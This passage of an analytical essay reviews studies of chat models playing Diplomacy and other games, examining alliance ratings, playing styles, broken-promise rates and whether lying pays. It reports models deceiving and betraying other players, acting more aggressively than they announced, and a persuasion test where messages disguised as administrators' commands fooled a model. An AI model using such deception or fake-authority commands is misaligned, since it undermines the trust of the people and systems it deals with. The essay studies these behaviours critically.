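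The instructions may also have put reasoned argument at a disadvantage to apologies, which directly target the recipient's rating of the persuader. In the prompt that Duffy and colleagues print, the persuader could use reason to turn the other powers against one another or towards itself. But a message that convinced Italy to distrust Austria, though excellent Diplomacy, would have counted as a failure if Italy still rated the persuader an enemy.

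Duffy and colleagues suggest that Mistral-Small may respond to "authentic displays of regret", but the apologies weren't authentic, because the persuader wrote them on instruction to get a better rating. If Mistral-Small can't tell these apologies from sincere ones, its response to them is a weakness much like its response to lies.

The persuader is Turkey in the main text but France in the preprint's appendix. The reference to France may be a mistake carried over from the benchmark, where the tested model always plays France, but readers can't be sure which neighbours the persuader had or what it could offer them. More importantly, Mistral-Small was the only model the persuader tried to persuade. It had the second-lowest score in the France benchmark, and a stronger player might be harder to fool or more open to a good argument.

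A better rating also doesn't mean that an attack will stop. Li and colleagues use a stricter test in two examples from human games, where they compare a player's requests with the orders that followed. In one, Turkey admitted that it had stabbed Russia earlier and proposed that Russia attack Warsaw and Moscow. Russia attacked both, and Turkey supported the attack on Moscow. But Russia might already have been planning those moves. To rule that out, researchers have to record players' intended orders before each conversation, as they did when people played against Cicero. Nobody has reported a similar test of persuasion between chat models in Diplomacy.

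### Friends, enemies and mutual ratings

After each round of messages, the chat models rate one another on a scale from Enemy to Ally. These ratings are the main evidence about alliances in their games. They are private, so a model can call a neighbour its ally in a message and still rate it as an enemy.

Most ratings are Neutral when a game starts. By the end they have spread towards both extremes, as expected after players have fought and helped one another.

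An alliance needs both players to be willing, so it matters whether they rate their relationship the same way. Duffy and colleagues found that when Kimi-K2, Grok 4 or DeepSeek's model rated a relationship, the other player gave the same rating 60 to 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4o rated more than 40 per cent of its relationships lower than the other player did. Llama 4 Maverick rated its relationships higher than the other player did about as often, for example by rating a player as an ally when that player rated it only as a friend.

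Chance may account for much of a 60 to 70 per cent match. If two players each chose Neutral 80 per cent of the time and spread their other choices evenly, they would match 65 per cent of the time by chance, but only 31 per cent if they chose Neutral half the time. The chance level depends on how common each rating was, and it must have changed during the game as the ratings spread out. Two players who call each other Enemy also count as a match, and Duffy and colleagues don't report how many of the matches were alliances.

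### Do the others unite against a leader?

Strong human players usually work together when one power gets close to 18 centres, because if it wins, everyone else loses. Once every centre has an owner, the other powers together hold at least as many centres as a leader who hasn't yet won. A leader with 14 faces 20, and a leader with 17 faces 17. But the others have to stop fighting among themselves, and someone has to help a recent enemy.

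As a player gained centres, its ratings of the others fell steeply in every model except Claude Opus 4. The others' ratings of that player stayed closer to neutral, although a coalition against it would need those ratings to fall.

The leader's view makes sense, since it can only reach 18 centres by taking them from the remaining players. The others have just as much reason to worry. Their milder ratings could mean that they missed the danger, or that distant powers felt safe because the leader was attacking someone else. A strong human player in a distant corner would see that they also lose if the leader wins. o3 seems to have benefited most from the others' slowness to react, keeping their goodwill even with a large army.

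Results on the board also suggest that coalitions were weak. With the most aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, although outright wins are uncommon in games between people. France could hardly have won so often if the other six powers had reliably combined against it. They may have seen the threat but lacked the skill to act on it. To stop a leader, players often have to support one another's units, which weak models find hard, so they would make poor partners even if they all agreed on the target.

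The only clear account of a coalition against a leader is Every's description of a tournament game in which o3 led the others against Gemini 2.5 Pro's Germany and then won. A strong model could therefore recognise a leader and rally opponents against it, but the other coalition members, after helping to stop Germany, did not stop o3.

Coalitions like this require players to change sides quickly, and play in the conquest game suggests that many models are slow to do so. People there negotiated with an average of 1.94 different opponents per game, compared with 1.60 for the mixture of models. People were also more likely than the models to attack someone they had negotiated with. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved much like the human players on both measures, so the newest models may be more flexible. In that game, though, objectives were secret and most of the map was hidden, so players often couldn't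 have known who was about to win. In Diplomacy the whole board is visible, so a model that fails to join a coalition against a leader with 15 centres could have seen how close that leader was to winning.

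## Do different models play in different styles?

Every's accounts of its June 2025 tournament describe OpenAI's o3 as a deceiver, Claude Opus 4 as unwilling to betray anyone, DeepSeek's R1 as given to theatrical threats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a capable attacker. If these descriptions are accurate, a player would benefit from knowing which model it was facing. But a model may look treacherous in one game because it had a weak neighbour, or peaceful because it never had a good chance to attack.

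### The tournament portraits

o3's style is documented in the most detail. According to Every, o3 played Italy in one game and told different stories to different players for more than 40 game years. It assured Germany, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while it arranged Germany's downfall. It also misled its partners in the coalition against Germany described earlier.

When Every launched the project, it wrote that Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". Firstpost describes a game in which a Claude model, whose version it doesn't give, started as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 used the prospect of a four-way draw to persuade Claude to change sides, then eliminated it and won. Claude looks trusting in this game, but not especially loyal, since it deserted Gemini.

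R1's reputation comes mainly from its threat to burn a fleet in the Black Sea, which it made unprovoked at the start of one game. Gemini's comes from its single win, in which it built alliances and then advanced quickly. In *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play a Strategy Game*, Lacort and Alfaro add that Gemini was vulnerable to manipulation, presumably because o3 had fooled it.

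The incidents for R1 and for Gemini's attacking play therefore come from one game each. Those for o3 come from at most three games, and could all come from the same one, since Gemini 2.5 Pro played in all of them. The team at Every watched dozens of games and may have based its impressions on more than these incidents. Checking those impressions would require data on how often each model had a good opportunity to betray another player and how often it did so.

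At least one Claude model behaved differently. *Game Moments Report*, a list of notable events in one of the project's games, describes a turn in Fall 1909. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing Italy, had confirmed several times to o3's Germany that the Italian army in Rumania would support a German attack on Warsaw, but the army held instead. The harness may have replaced an invalid support order with a hold. However, Claude had also been talking with Turkey about acting against Germany, which makes a deliberate choice more likely.

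The best evidence for this description of Opus 4 is that it was the only model whose ratings of its rivals didn't fall much as it gained centres. Those ratings are private, so they weren't just politeness, but a model can still attack a neighbour it rates as a friend.

### How aggressive are their messages?

Duffy and colleagues measured the tone of messages from Kimi-K2, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small over 20 games each. All four played the same country in the benchmark, with the same prompt and opponents, so these factors can't explain a difference between the models.

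Duffy and colleagues scored the messages with distilbert-base-uncased-emotion, a small language model trained to estimate how likely a short English text is to express each of six emotions: sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise. They call their measure "aggression", which presumably means the anger score. They averaged it over each model's messages as the game went on.

Kimi-K2's aggression started high and levelled off in mid-game, while Qwen3 became more aggressive over time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small scored below 0.2 throughout, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

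The classifier's scores measure how angry a model sounds, which may have little to do with how it treats its neighbours. The classifier learned from Twitter posts, which rarely involve negotiating over territory, and it scores a message's wording rather than its purpose. When o3 told Kimi-K2 that "an honourable withdrawal now spares further bloodshed", it was demanding surrender, but the courteous wording might well get a low score. A friendly proposal for a joint attack could get a high one because it mentions war so often. Lies are a bigger problem, because a player planning an invasion has good reason to sound warm.

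Even so, the difference in tone between Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably real. They did about equally well in the benchmark, so winning or losing more doesn't explain why Kimi-K2 sounded angrier. Their similar results also show that a calm player can do as well as an angry one.

Qwen3's rise is harder to interpret. Models generally sent more aggressive messages as they gained units and when their relationships were worse. The correlation between aggression and the average relationship was between −0.75 and −0.93 for every model except Mistral-Small, whose tone and relationships both hardly changed. But models gain units and relationships deteriorate over most games. Harsh messages may damage relationships, bad relationships may lead to harsh messages, or both may change as the game progresses.

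### What they promise, and how they see the others

Duffy and colleagues also had a judge model, GPT-4o, sort the promises that each model made as France in eight games.

| Type of promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence: not to attack, or to protect | 7.9% | 14.7% | 13.3% | 27.8% |
| Neutrality: to stay out of a conflict | 48.8% | 41.8% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
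| Offence: to join an attack | 25.6% | 25.2% | 47.9% | 5.4% |
| Support: to help another player's units or position | 17.7% | 18.3% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

Kimi-K2 stands out for promising joint attacks, which made up almost half of its promises, compared with a twentieth of Mistral-Small's. Mistral-Small mostly offered support and peace.

Some of the smaller differences may come from overlap between the categories. A promise to leave Italy alone could count as defence or neutrality, and an offer to support someone's attack could count as support or offence, but the judge had to choose one. Defence and neutrality together account for 57 per cent of Qwen3's promises, 56 per cent of Gemini's and 60 per cent of Mistral-Small's, with only Kimi-K2 clearly lower at 44 per cent. When one set of messages contained several promises, the researchers kept only the one the judge was most confident about, which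 favours promises in explicit language.

Qwen3 and Gemini made almost the same mix of promises, but Qwen3 sounded increasingly angry while Gemini stayed calm, so tone and promises are separate parts of a model's style. Duffy and colleagues still sort the models into single types, calling Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 aggressive, Gemini diplomatic and Mistral-Small unpredictable. "Unpredictable" is an odd label for Mistral-Small, which had the steadiest tone and relationships. The label may refer to how much Mistral-Small's record of keeping promises varied between games, but Qwen3's and Gemini's records also varied widely.

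Duffy and colleagues also treat a model's optimism or pessimism about relationships as part of its personality. GPT-4o, for example, gave other players low ratings, while Llama 4 Maverick gave them high ones. But some of this difference could come from how well each model was doing. As a model gains centres, its ratings of the others fall faster than their ratings of it, so a model that often leads will look pessimistic even if it has no such tendency. A fair comparison would use ratings from models with the same number of centres.

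### Kimi-K2 as bully and victim

Duffy and colleagues describe two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved in opposite ways. In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and a much weaker model, Devstral-Small, played Italy. In the Fall 1906 ultimatum described earlier, Kimi-K2 complained that two Italian armies were threatening Munich and warned that unless Italy withdrew them, Munich, Venice and Trieste would all be French by 1907.

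Italy complied, but Kimi-K2 invaded three turns later, in Spring 1908. It wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy, that taking Rome would disrupt Italy's position in the south, and that a fleet in the Tyrrhenian Sea could support the attack. The agreement doesn't appear in the printed entry.

In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. By Fall 1903 Russia was ready to retake Sevastopol, but Turkey still had defensible positions in Constantinople and Ankara. o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed, giving up one of its three home centres. Russia took Constantinople and then moved against Ankara.

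Kimi-K2 kept pleading for cooperation, but by Fall 1905 it had lost its last centre. Duffy and colleagues describe its reply to o3's offer of an honourable exit as a gracious surrender. In another message from the same exchange, however, Kimi-K2 defiantly wrote that Turkey would die but "the monster you have unleashed will turn on its creators", and signed itself "The Sultan".

Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. They call this "sophisticated opponent modeling" in their preprint but drop "sophisticated" in the published version. To adapt in this way, Kimi-K2 would have had to recognize that Russia, played by o3, was a strong player. The prompts in the paper identify the other players only by country, so they would not have revealed that Russia was o3. Kimi-K2 could have inferred Russia's strength from three years of its moves and messages, but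 the published extracts don't show it doing so.

The situations also differed in almost every other way. Kimi-K2 was expanding and making threats when it played France, but losing ground and receiving threats when it played Turkey. A model might threaten when it is strong and make concessions when it is weak, even if it has no idea how skilled its opponents are.

In both games, the stronger power made a threat, the weaker one gave way, and the stronger one attacked anyway. Kimi-K2 was the stronger power when it played France against Devstral-Small, and the weaker one when it faced o3's Russia. The games could be evidence of how chat models generally respond to threats, rather than of anything peculiar to Kimi-K2.

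Critical state analysis could separate these explanations. The researchers could replay Fall 1903 from the same position with Devstral-Small playing Russia, then again with o3's demand in milder language. If Kimi-K2 still gave up Constantinople to Devstral-Small, its opponent's strength could hardly be the reason. They could also give Kimi-K2 the stronger position against o3. Duffy and colleagues report no such test, so the two games show only that Kimi-K2 can play both parts.

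### The same families in the prisoner's dilemma

The idea that each model has its own strategic character comes partly from a simpler game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

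After every round, the match ended with a fixed probability that the players knew in advance. This probability determines whether defecting scores more than cooperating. One possible opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. If the chance of ending is 75 per cent, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so against this opponent always cooperating has an expected score of 3 × 1.33 = 4 points and always defecting 5 + 0.33 = 5.33. If the chance is only 10 per cent, cooperating scores about 29 points and defecting about 14.

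The models played against each other and ten hand-written strategies, and the more successful players got more copies in the next phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated far less when games were likely to be short. It cooperated in 85.2 per cent of its moves when the chance of the game ending was 10 per cent, but in only 2.2 per cent when the chance was 75 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated more in the shorter games, with its rate rising from 87.6 to 95.7 per cent, and it died out in them.

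Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model with a "strategic fingerprint", its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Their last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

| What happened in the previous round | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Claude 3 Haiku cooperates | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
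| Only the opponent defected | 47.3% | 62.6% | 9.1% |
| Only the model defected | 32.3% | 64.7% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 16.3% | 39.7% | 15.1% |

All three models almost always kept cooperating when things were going well. After a defection, Claude was the most willing to make peace, while Gemini seldom was.

Claude Haiku's result fits the tournament's portrait of Opus 4, although Haiku is a much smaller and older model. GPT-4o mini's result is the opposite of what the portrait of o3 would suggest, since it trusted its opponents even when that ruined it. Lacort and Alfaro suggest that each model reflects its creators' values, with o3 displaying the ruthless efficiency of Silicon Valley. GPT-4o mini's behavior counts against this, because OpenAI made both models.

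Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most useful case because it appears in both studies. Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "strategically ruthless", while in Diplomacy Duffy and colleagues found it calm and, of the four models they tracked, the most likely to keep its promises. The two descriptions are compatible if Gemini keeps to an arrangement until another player breaks it and then punishes that player, which is how it played most of the longer matches. But in very short matches it defected almost every time, unprovoked. Whether Gemini looks reliable or ruthless could depend on how much longer the game is likely to last.

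The evidence for these fingerprints is limited, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and Haiku played in just one. The players also couldn't send messages, so the results can't show whether a model that cooperates would also tell the truth.

### Does a style belong to the model?

The models' styles changed with their opponents. In a field made up mostly of hand-written strategies, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it. In the last tournament, where the opponents were mainly other language models, it did so 47.3 per cent of the time, even though the chance of ending was 10 per cent in both. Gemini's rate rose from 3.4 to 9.1 per cent. GPT-4o mini was more forgiving than Gemini in both tournaments, so the models' ranking was more stable than their rates.

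How often a model cooperates can depend more on its version than on its developer. When the chance of the game ending was 10 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated in 63.1 per cent of its moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85.2 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 87.6 per cent.

Different prompts can make the same model play differently. The aggressive instructions described earlier turned Mistral-Small from a passive player into an active one. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompts alone switched a model from cooperative to adversarial negotiation. The benchmark models all received the same prompt, but some of the apparent differences in their styles could come from how literally they took its advice to "expand aggressively".

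The country a model plays may also affect its style. Every reports that R1 changed personality depending on which power it played, and Kimi-K2 wrote as a sultan when it played Turkey. A country's name may give a model a historical role to act out, and its position on the map determines whom it can threaten. Duffy and colleagues measured tone and promises only for France, so they can't say whether Kimi-K2 would be as belligerent playing Austria, which has enemies on every side.

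The same model with the same instructions can look honest at one point in a game and deceptive at another. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three newer models play out nuclear crises. Each turn, they announced an intended action before choosing the real one. Claude nearly always did what it had announced while the stakes were low. Once the conflict turned nuclear, 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne adds, in King's College London's *Shall we play a game?*, that Claude used this strategy only in scenarios without a deadline.

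Gemini's announcements in those crises matched its actions only half the time, compared with 72 to 75 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much more dependable in the Diplomacy games, although both the model and the game were different.

Claude Opus 4 seemed honest in Diplomacy, but two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, deceived the other players in every run of *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one player knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or lure them in. This doesn't prove that Opus 4 was less honest than it seemed, because it was an earlier model playing a different game. Deception rates in *Four Bridges* ranged from 59 to 100 per cent among the Claude models and from 6 to 90 per cent among the GPT models, so a player who knew only which company made its opponent would have learned very little about whether to trust it.

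## How often do models break their promises, and does it pay?

The broken promises described so far come from a few games that people picked because they were striking. Duffy and colleagues also counted broken promises systematically, for four models playing France in the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, at 35.2 per cent, and Kimi-K2 the largest, at 51.2 per cent.

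The paper's "betrayal rates" count broken promises, meaning stated commitments that a player's next orders don't fulfil, for whatever reason. A broken promise is a betrayal only if the player breaks it on purpose, for gain, against someone who relied on it.

### How the count works

Duffy and colleagues used two instances of GPT-4o as judge models. The first found France's promises in eight games per model and sorted them into the four types described earlier: defence, neutrality, offence and support. The second compared each promise with France's next orders and labelled it kept or broken.

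The instructions in Duffy and colleagues' preprint define a promise broadly. The definition covers "I will", "I won't", "Let's", "We should", conditional offers, and general statements about future cooperation, so a suggestion could count as a promise even if the other player turned it down. The breaches in the second judge's instructions are a direct attack, support for someone else's attack, and a failure to act.

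To check the labels, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The runs agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa has the same formula as the AC1 statistic described earlier but estimates chance agreement differently. A kappa of 0.5 means the runs got halfway from chance agreement, which must have been 68 per cent, to perfect agreement. They say this validates their approach, but all three judges were the same model, so the test measures how consistent GPT-4o is, and a person might still disagree with it. They describe the check as covering messages, so it may have tested only the search for promises and not the decision about whether France kept them.

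| Share of promises broken | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Neutrality | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| Offence | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| All types, weighted by how often the model made each | 44.2% | 34.2% | 51.2% | 46.2% |

The last row is calculated from the other rows and the mix of promises given earlier. It matches the published average for Kimi-K2 but is one point below Gemini's, perhaps because the published figure weights all eight games equally, regardless of length.

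Duffy and colleagues don't say how many promises they counted, but their percentages imply a minimum. Mistral-Small broke 78.1 per cent of its offence promises, which are offers of joint attack, and that rate requires at least 32 promises, 25 of them broken. Offence made up 5.4 per cent of the model's promises, so if the table pools all eight games, it made at least about 590 in total. That is enough for a fairly precise overall rate, but if only 32 were offers of joint attack, the rate for those has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Promises from the same game also aren't independent, and the rates varied widely between games for every model except Kimi-K2.

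Duffy and colleagues conclude that size has no clear effect on reliability, because Gemini 2.5 Flash broke fewer promises than Kimi-K2, which they take to be smaller. This comparison can't support the conclusion, because Gemini's size is unpublished and Kimi-K2 is very large.

### Why Kimi-K2 broke more promises than Gemini

Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were offers of a joint attack, which all four models broke more often than not. Its high overall rate might therefore come from the kind of promises it made. One way to test this is to keep Kimi-K2's rate for each type and swap in Gemini's mix:

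Kimi-K2's own mix: 0.133 × 49.3 + 0.304 × 29.9 + 0.479 × 61.6 + 0.084 × 71.8 = 51.2

Gemini's mix: 0.147 × 49.3 + 0.418 × 29.9 + 0.252 × 61.6 + 0.183 × 71.8 = 48.4

With Gemini's mix, Kimi-K2 would have broken about 48 per cent of its promises, compared with Gemini's actual 34 per cent. Gemini would have broken 39.8 per cent with Kimi-K2's mix. The mix therefore accounts for between 3 and 6 points of the 17-point gap between them.

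Most of the remaining gap comes from promises of restraint (defence and neutrality), of which Kimi-K2 broke 36 per cent and Gemini 13 per cent. The two models broke promises to act (offence and support) at almost the same rate, 63 per cent for Kimi-K2 and 62 per cent for Gemini.

This is some evidence that Kimi-K2 really was more treacherous. A model can easily fail to deliver support by accident, but it usually has to order an attack to break a promise of peace. The restraint figures are probably the closest thing in the paper to betrayal rates, but they include some other failures because the defence category includes promises to protect another player as well as promises not to attack.

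### When is a broken promise a betrayal?

Suppose France promises Germany that its army in Burgundy will support a German army moving from Ruhr to Belgium. France has to write "A BUR S A RUH - BEL". The list of orders in its prompt doesn't include this one, because it covers support only for France's own units. If France gets the order wrong and the harness substitutes a hold, Germany loses the support and the judge can record a broken promise, even though nobody betrayed Germany.

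The game engine rejected only 6 to 14 per cent of orders overall, so invalid orders can't explain most of the broken promises unless they were heavily concentrated in promised moves. A tendency to hold may explain more. With the baseline prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 per cent of the time, and it had the highest rate of broken promises for both joint attacks and support. A model that promises an attack and then holds may have deceived its partner, or it may have fallen back on its usual order.

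Plans can also change during a negotiation. The models exchange three rounds of messages, so France might offer Germany support in the first round and agree to something else in the third. The researchers selected the promise the judge was most confident about, which may not be the latest one. Conditional promises cause a similar problem. If France promises to withdraw from Piedmont if Italy leaves Tyrolia, and Italy refuses, France is free to stay. The printed prompt for the second judge includes the promises and the actions that followed, but not the other player's replies, so the judge could easily miss the refusal.

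These problems all inflate the count, but checking only the next set of orders can also hide betrayals. The clearest betrayal in the paper is when Kimi-K2, playing France, invaded Italy after its ultimatum. But the method would probably count the promise as kept, because France's next orders matched what it had said and the attack came three turns later.

The second judge also had to label each breach as made under pressure, opportunistic, strategic or chaotic. Those labels might have helped to separate betrayals from blunders, but Duffy and colleagues don't report them. The labels would have been guesses anyway, because the judge saw France's orders but not its private diary. *When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of simpler repeated games, deals with this by having each model record a private plan before it makes a public announcement.

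### Do models break the promises that cost them most?

Duffy and colleagues write that the models tend to make promises that are easy to keep, such as neutrality, and to break the ones that would most limit their freedom. They call this "an emergent understanding of strategic cost".

Neutrality was the most common promise for only two of the four models, Qwen3 and Gemini. Kimi-K2 most often promised joint attacks, and Mistral-Small most often promised support, which it failed to provide three times out of four.

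A promise not to attack a neighbour can limit a player more than a promise of support, which commits one unit for one turn. It can rule out the best captures on the board for every nearby unit. If France promises Italy peace, for example, it can't take Venice or Rome for as long as it keeps its word. Promises of peace were still among those the models kept best, though we might expect them to break these most often if they were trying to avoid restrictive commitments.

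A simpler explanation is that some promises are much harder to keep by accident. Suppose a player chooses at random among ten possible orders for a unit. It would break a promise to give one particular support order 90 per cent of the time, but a promise not to enter one particular province only 10 per cent of the time, because the other nine orders all keep it. Ranking the types of promise by how often this player breaks them would give the same result as for the chat models, even though the player has no understanding of strategy.

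The models did better than this on promises to act, keeping between a fifth and two fifths of them, so their promises and orders were connected. Several also broke far more than one in ten of their promises of restraint, although France would usually have more than one unit near a border and so more chances to break such a promise. The comparison with the random player shows that the ranking alone is no evidence of a strategy, though it doesn't rule one out.

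Duffy and colleagues also found that models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, whom the researchers describe as natural allies early in the game and competitors later. This could also happen because models have more chances to break promises to neighbours. France can't attack Turkey in 1902, so it will keep a promise of peace with Turkey whatever it intends, but it could break one with Italy or Germany at any time.

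### Letting players label their own lies

Human players can report their own intentions. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) had people from the Diplomacy community mark each message they sent as truthful or not, and had recipients mark whether they believed it. In one exchange, Russia sent Turkey two messages saying where two Russian armies were going and asking for support, and marked both as lies. Turkey replied that it didn't mind helping, and marked the reply as truthful.

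The 12 games contain 17,289 messages, and the senders marked 842 of them, about 5 per cent, as lies. Duffy and colleagues' rates for chat models are seven to ten times as high, but the two measures aren't directly comparable, because theirs are shares of promises and the 5 per cent is a share of all messages, including greetings and small talk. They didn't run their judges on human games, so we don't know what rate people would have by the same method.

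Self-labelling records what the sender meant at the time. If a player sincerely promises support and then changes its mind, the message isn't a lie, although the promise is broken. The method depends on players to label their lies honestly, but it avoids counting a badly written order as deceit.

It also catches lies that comparing messages with orders would miss. *Should I Trust You?*, a 2025 paper by Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, sorts the 842 human lies into types. About a third of them, 286, were deceptive proposals about moves. The rest included 28 messages that feigned trust or loyalty, 24 that withheld information and 27 false excuses, and most of the others went into a general category. A model could tell many such lies without breaking any promise about its orders.

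### Is the offer too good to be true?

The detector in *Should I Trust You?* looks for offers that would tempt their target and profit the sender if the target were fooled. It first translates a message into a formal list of proposed orders, then uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is for each player. In the attack on Trieste described earlier, Italy might suggest that Austria send its Vienna army to fight Russia, and promise to leave Trieste alone. The detector would calculate three quantities:

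Bait = u_A(â_A, â_I) − u_A(a_A, â_I)

Switch = u_A(â_A, â_I) − u_A(â_A, a_I)

Edge = u_I(â_A, a_I) − u_I(a_A, a_I)

Here u_A and u_I are the values of the position for Austria and Italy, â marks the proposed orders, and a marks the orders each power would otherwise give. Bait is what Austria gains by sending its army away if Italy keeps its word. Switch is what Austria loses if it sends the army away and Italy attacks. Edge is how much Austria's cooperation helps Italy's attack. A small neural network flags messages based on these three values and the message's wording.

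In a test set of 1,000 human messages, 80 of which were lies, the detector flagged 20 messages. Of these, 19 (95 per cent) were lies, so it found only 23.8 per cent of all the lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that it could evaluate. When people corrected the translations of the other 20 by hand, the share of lies it found rose to 30 per cent.

The paper's comparison model is Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model that was given the message, the position and the orders Cicero expected from the sender. Llama flagged 45.5 per cent of messages as lies, but fewer than one in ten of those were lies. It found 55 per cent of the lies, while flagging the same number of messages at random would have found about 45 per cent. It tended to treat any difference between the message and Cicero's predicted orders as deception, even though a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable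 moves.

Llama's failure shows how a judge model can overcount deceit when it treats a mismatch in orders as a lie. It doesn't mean that GPT-4o's labels in Duffy and colleagues' study were as bad. GPT-4o is a larger model, and its task was easier because it saw the orders that France actually gave.

The detector did less well on a larger collection of games involving people and Cicero. Reviewers compared the flagged messages with the senders' later orders and agreed with 72.7 per cent of the flags. But they were checking for broken promises, so some of the flags they agreed with could have been honest changes of plan.

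The detector's only false alarm in the first test came when Germany kept its word on a deal it had offered Russia, though it could have profited from breaking it. The detector identifies an incentive to break a deal, which doesn't prove that a player intends to. A similar calculation would still be useful for judging the chat models' broken promises. A breach that gained France nothing was probably a mistake, while one that won it a centre at the victim's expense is more likely to have been a betrayal.

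### Does lying win games?

Every's summary of its tournament linked success with lying, but Duffy and colleagues' later benchmark doesn't show that stronger players broke more promises.

| Model | Promises broken | Promises of restraint broken | Score as France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 51.2% | 36% | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 13% | 39.5 |
| Qwen3 (score is for the 235B version) | 44.2% | 27% | 35.4 |
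| Mistral-Small | 46.2% | 26% | 31.1 |

The two best players had the highest and lowest rates of broken promises, and their scores differed by much less than the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke more promises than Gemini and did far worse. Four models are too few to rule out a modest benefit from breaking promises, but Gemini did well against these opponents while keeping most of its promises of peace.

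Comparing different models is also a poor way to measure the value of a lie, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test would have the same model play the same position with and without permission to break promises. The persuasion experiment was closer to this, since the researchers told each persuader which method to use. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and messages disguised as administrators' commands succeeded 31 per cent of the time. But a fake command exploits a chat model's tendency to follow instructions and has little to do with Diplomacy. Neither figure shows whether the persuader gained any centres.

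There is better evidence that lying helps the liar in two-player bargaining. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate over a job offer, a licence and the price of a service. Each side has a private fallback if the talks fail, and the "pie" is the total amount by which a deal improves on the two fallbacks. For example, if a seller would accept as little as $100 and a buyer would pay up to $140, the pie is $40, and a price of $130 gives the seller three quarters of it. Judge models labelled the lies without knowing which model they were assessing.

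Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 deals from the two scenarios with several issues to settle. The side that lied more tended to get a larger share. A lie rate 100 percentage points higher than the other side's was associated with an expected share 3.23 points larger. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two lie rates was associated with an increase of about 1.9 points in share. The analysis controlled for the identity of both models, so the result isn't explained simply by stronger models lying more.

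The benefit is small, and the analysis may overstate it. The analysis includes only negotiations that ended in a deal good for both sides, so it leaves out any talks that collapsed because of a lie. The lies also may not have caused the larger shares. A model that bargains hard might both exaggerate its other offers and refuse to make concessions, and the refusals could explain its larger share.

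Some honest models did well, and some frequent liars did badly, especially when price was the only issue:

| Model | Lie rate, several issues | Share of pie | Lie rate, price only | Share of pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.4% | 58.9% | 36.2% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 55.7% | 28.9% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.3% | 53.6% | 50.4% | 41.7% |
| Grok 4 | 6.7% | 51.7% | 20.6% | 52.8% |
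| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 49.8% | 35.4% | 51.0% |

Grok 4 lied far less than GPT-5.2 and got a slightly larger share of the value in both kinds of negotiation. GPT-5 also lied less than GPT-5.2 in both, and its shares were about 6 and 12 percentage points larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in half the cases when haggling over price but got one of the smallest shares. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models lie more when haggling over price because their claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check.

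In *PieArena*, models with better reputations, as scored by a judge model, tended to get smaller shares. This may be because negotiators who give a lot away seem pleasant and end up with less, not because a good reputation hurts them. A good reputation also has little time to help, since the talks last at most six rounds.

The lies in *PieArena* also differ from those in Diplomacy. They are mostly bluffs about costs and alternatives, and neither side can break a deal once they agree, because the terms determine what each receives. In Diplomacy nothing enforces a deal, but the victim of a broken promise usually still has armies next turn and can warn other players.

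Lying is also optional in Diplomacy, unlike in some other games researchers use to study deceit. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which an evil team must lie to win because it has to hide its leader's identity from everyone else. An honest Diplomacy player can win if its allies keep helping it, so the value of a lie depends on how other players respond once they discover it. Duffy and colleagues recorded how the powers rated one another after every round of messages, but they don't report whether a model's neighbours trusted it less after it broke a promise.

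## Is betrayal planned, or imitated from writing about the game?

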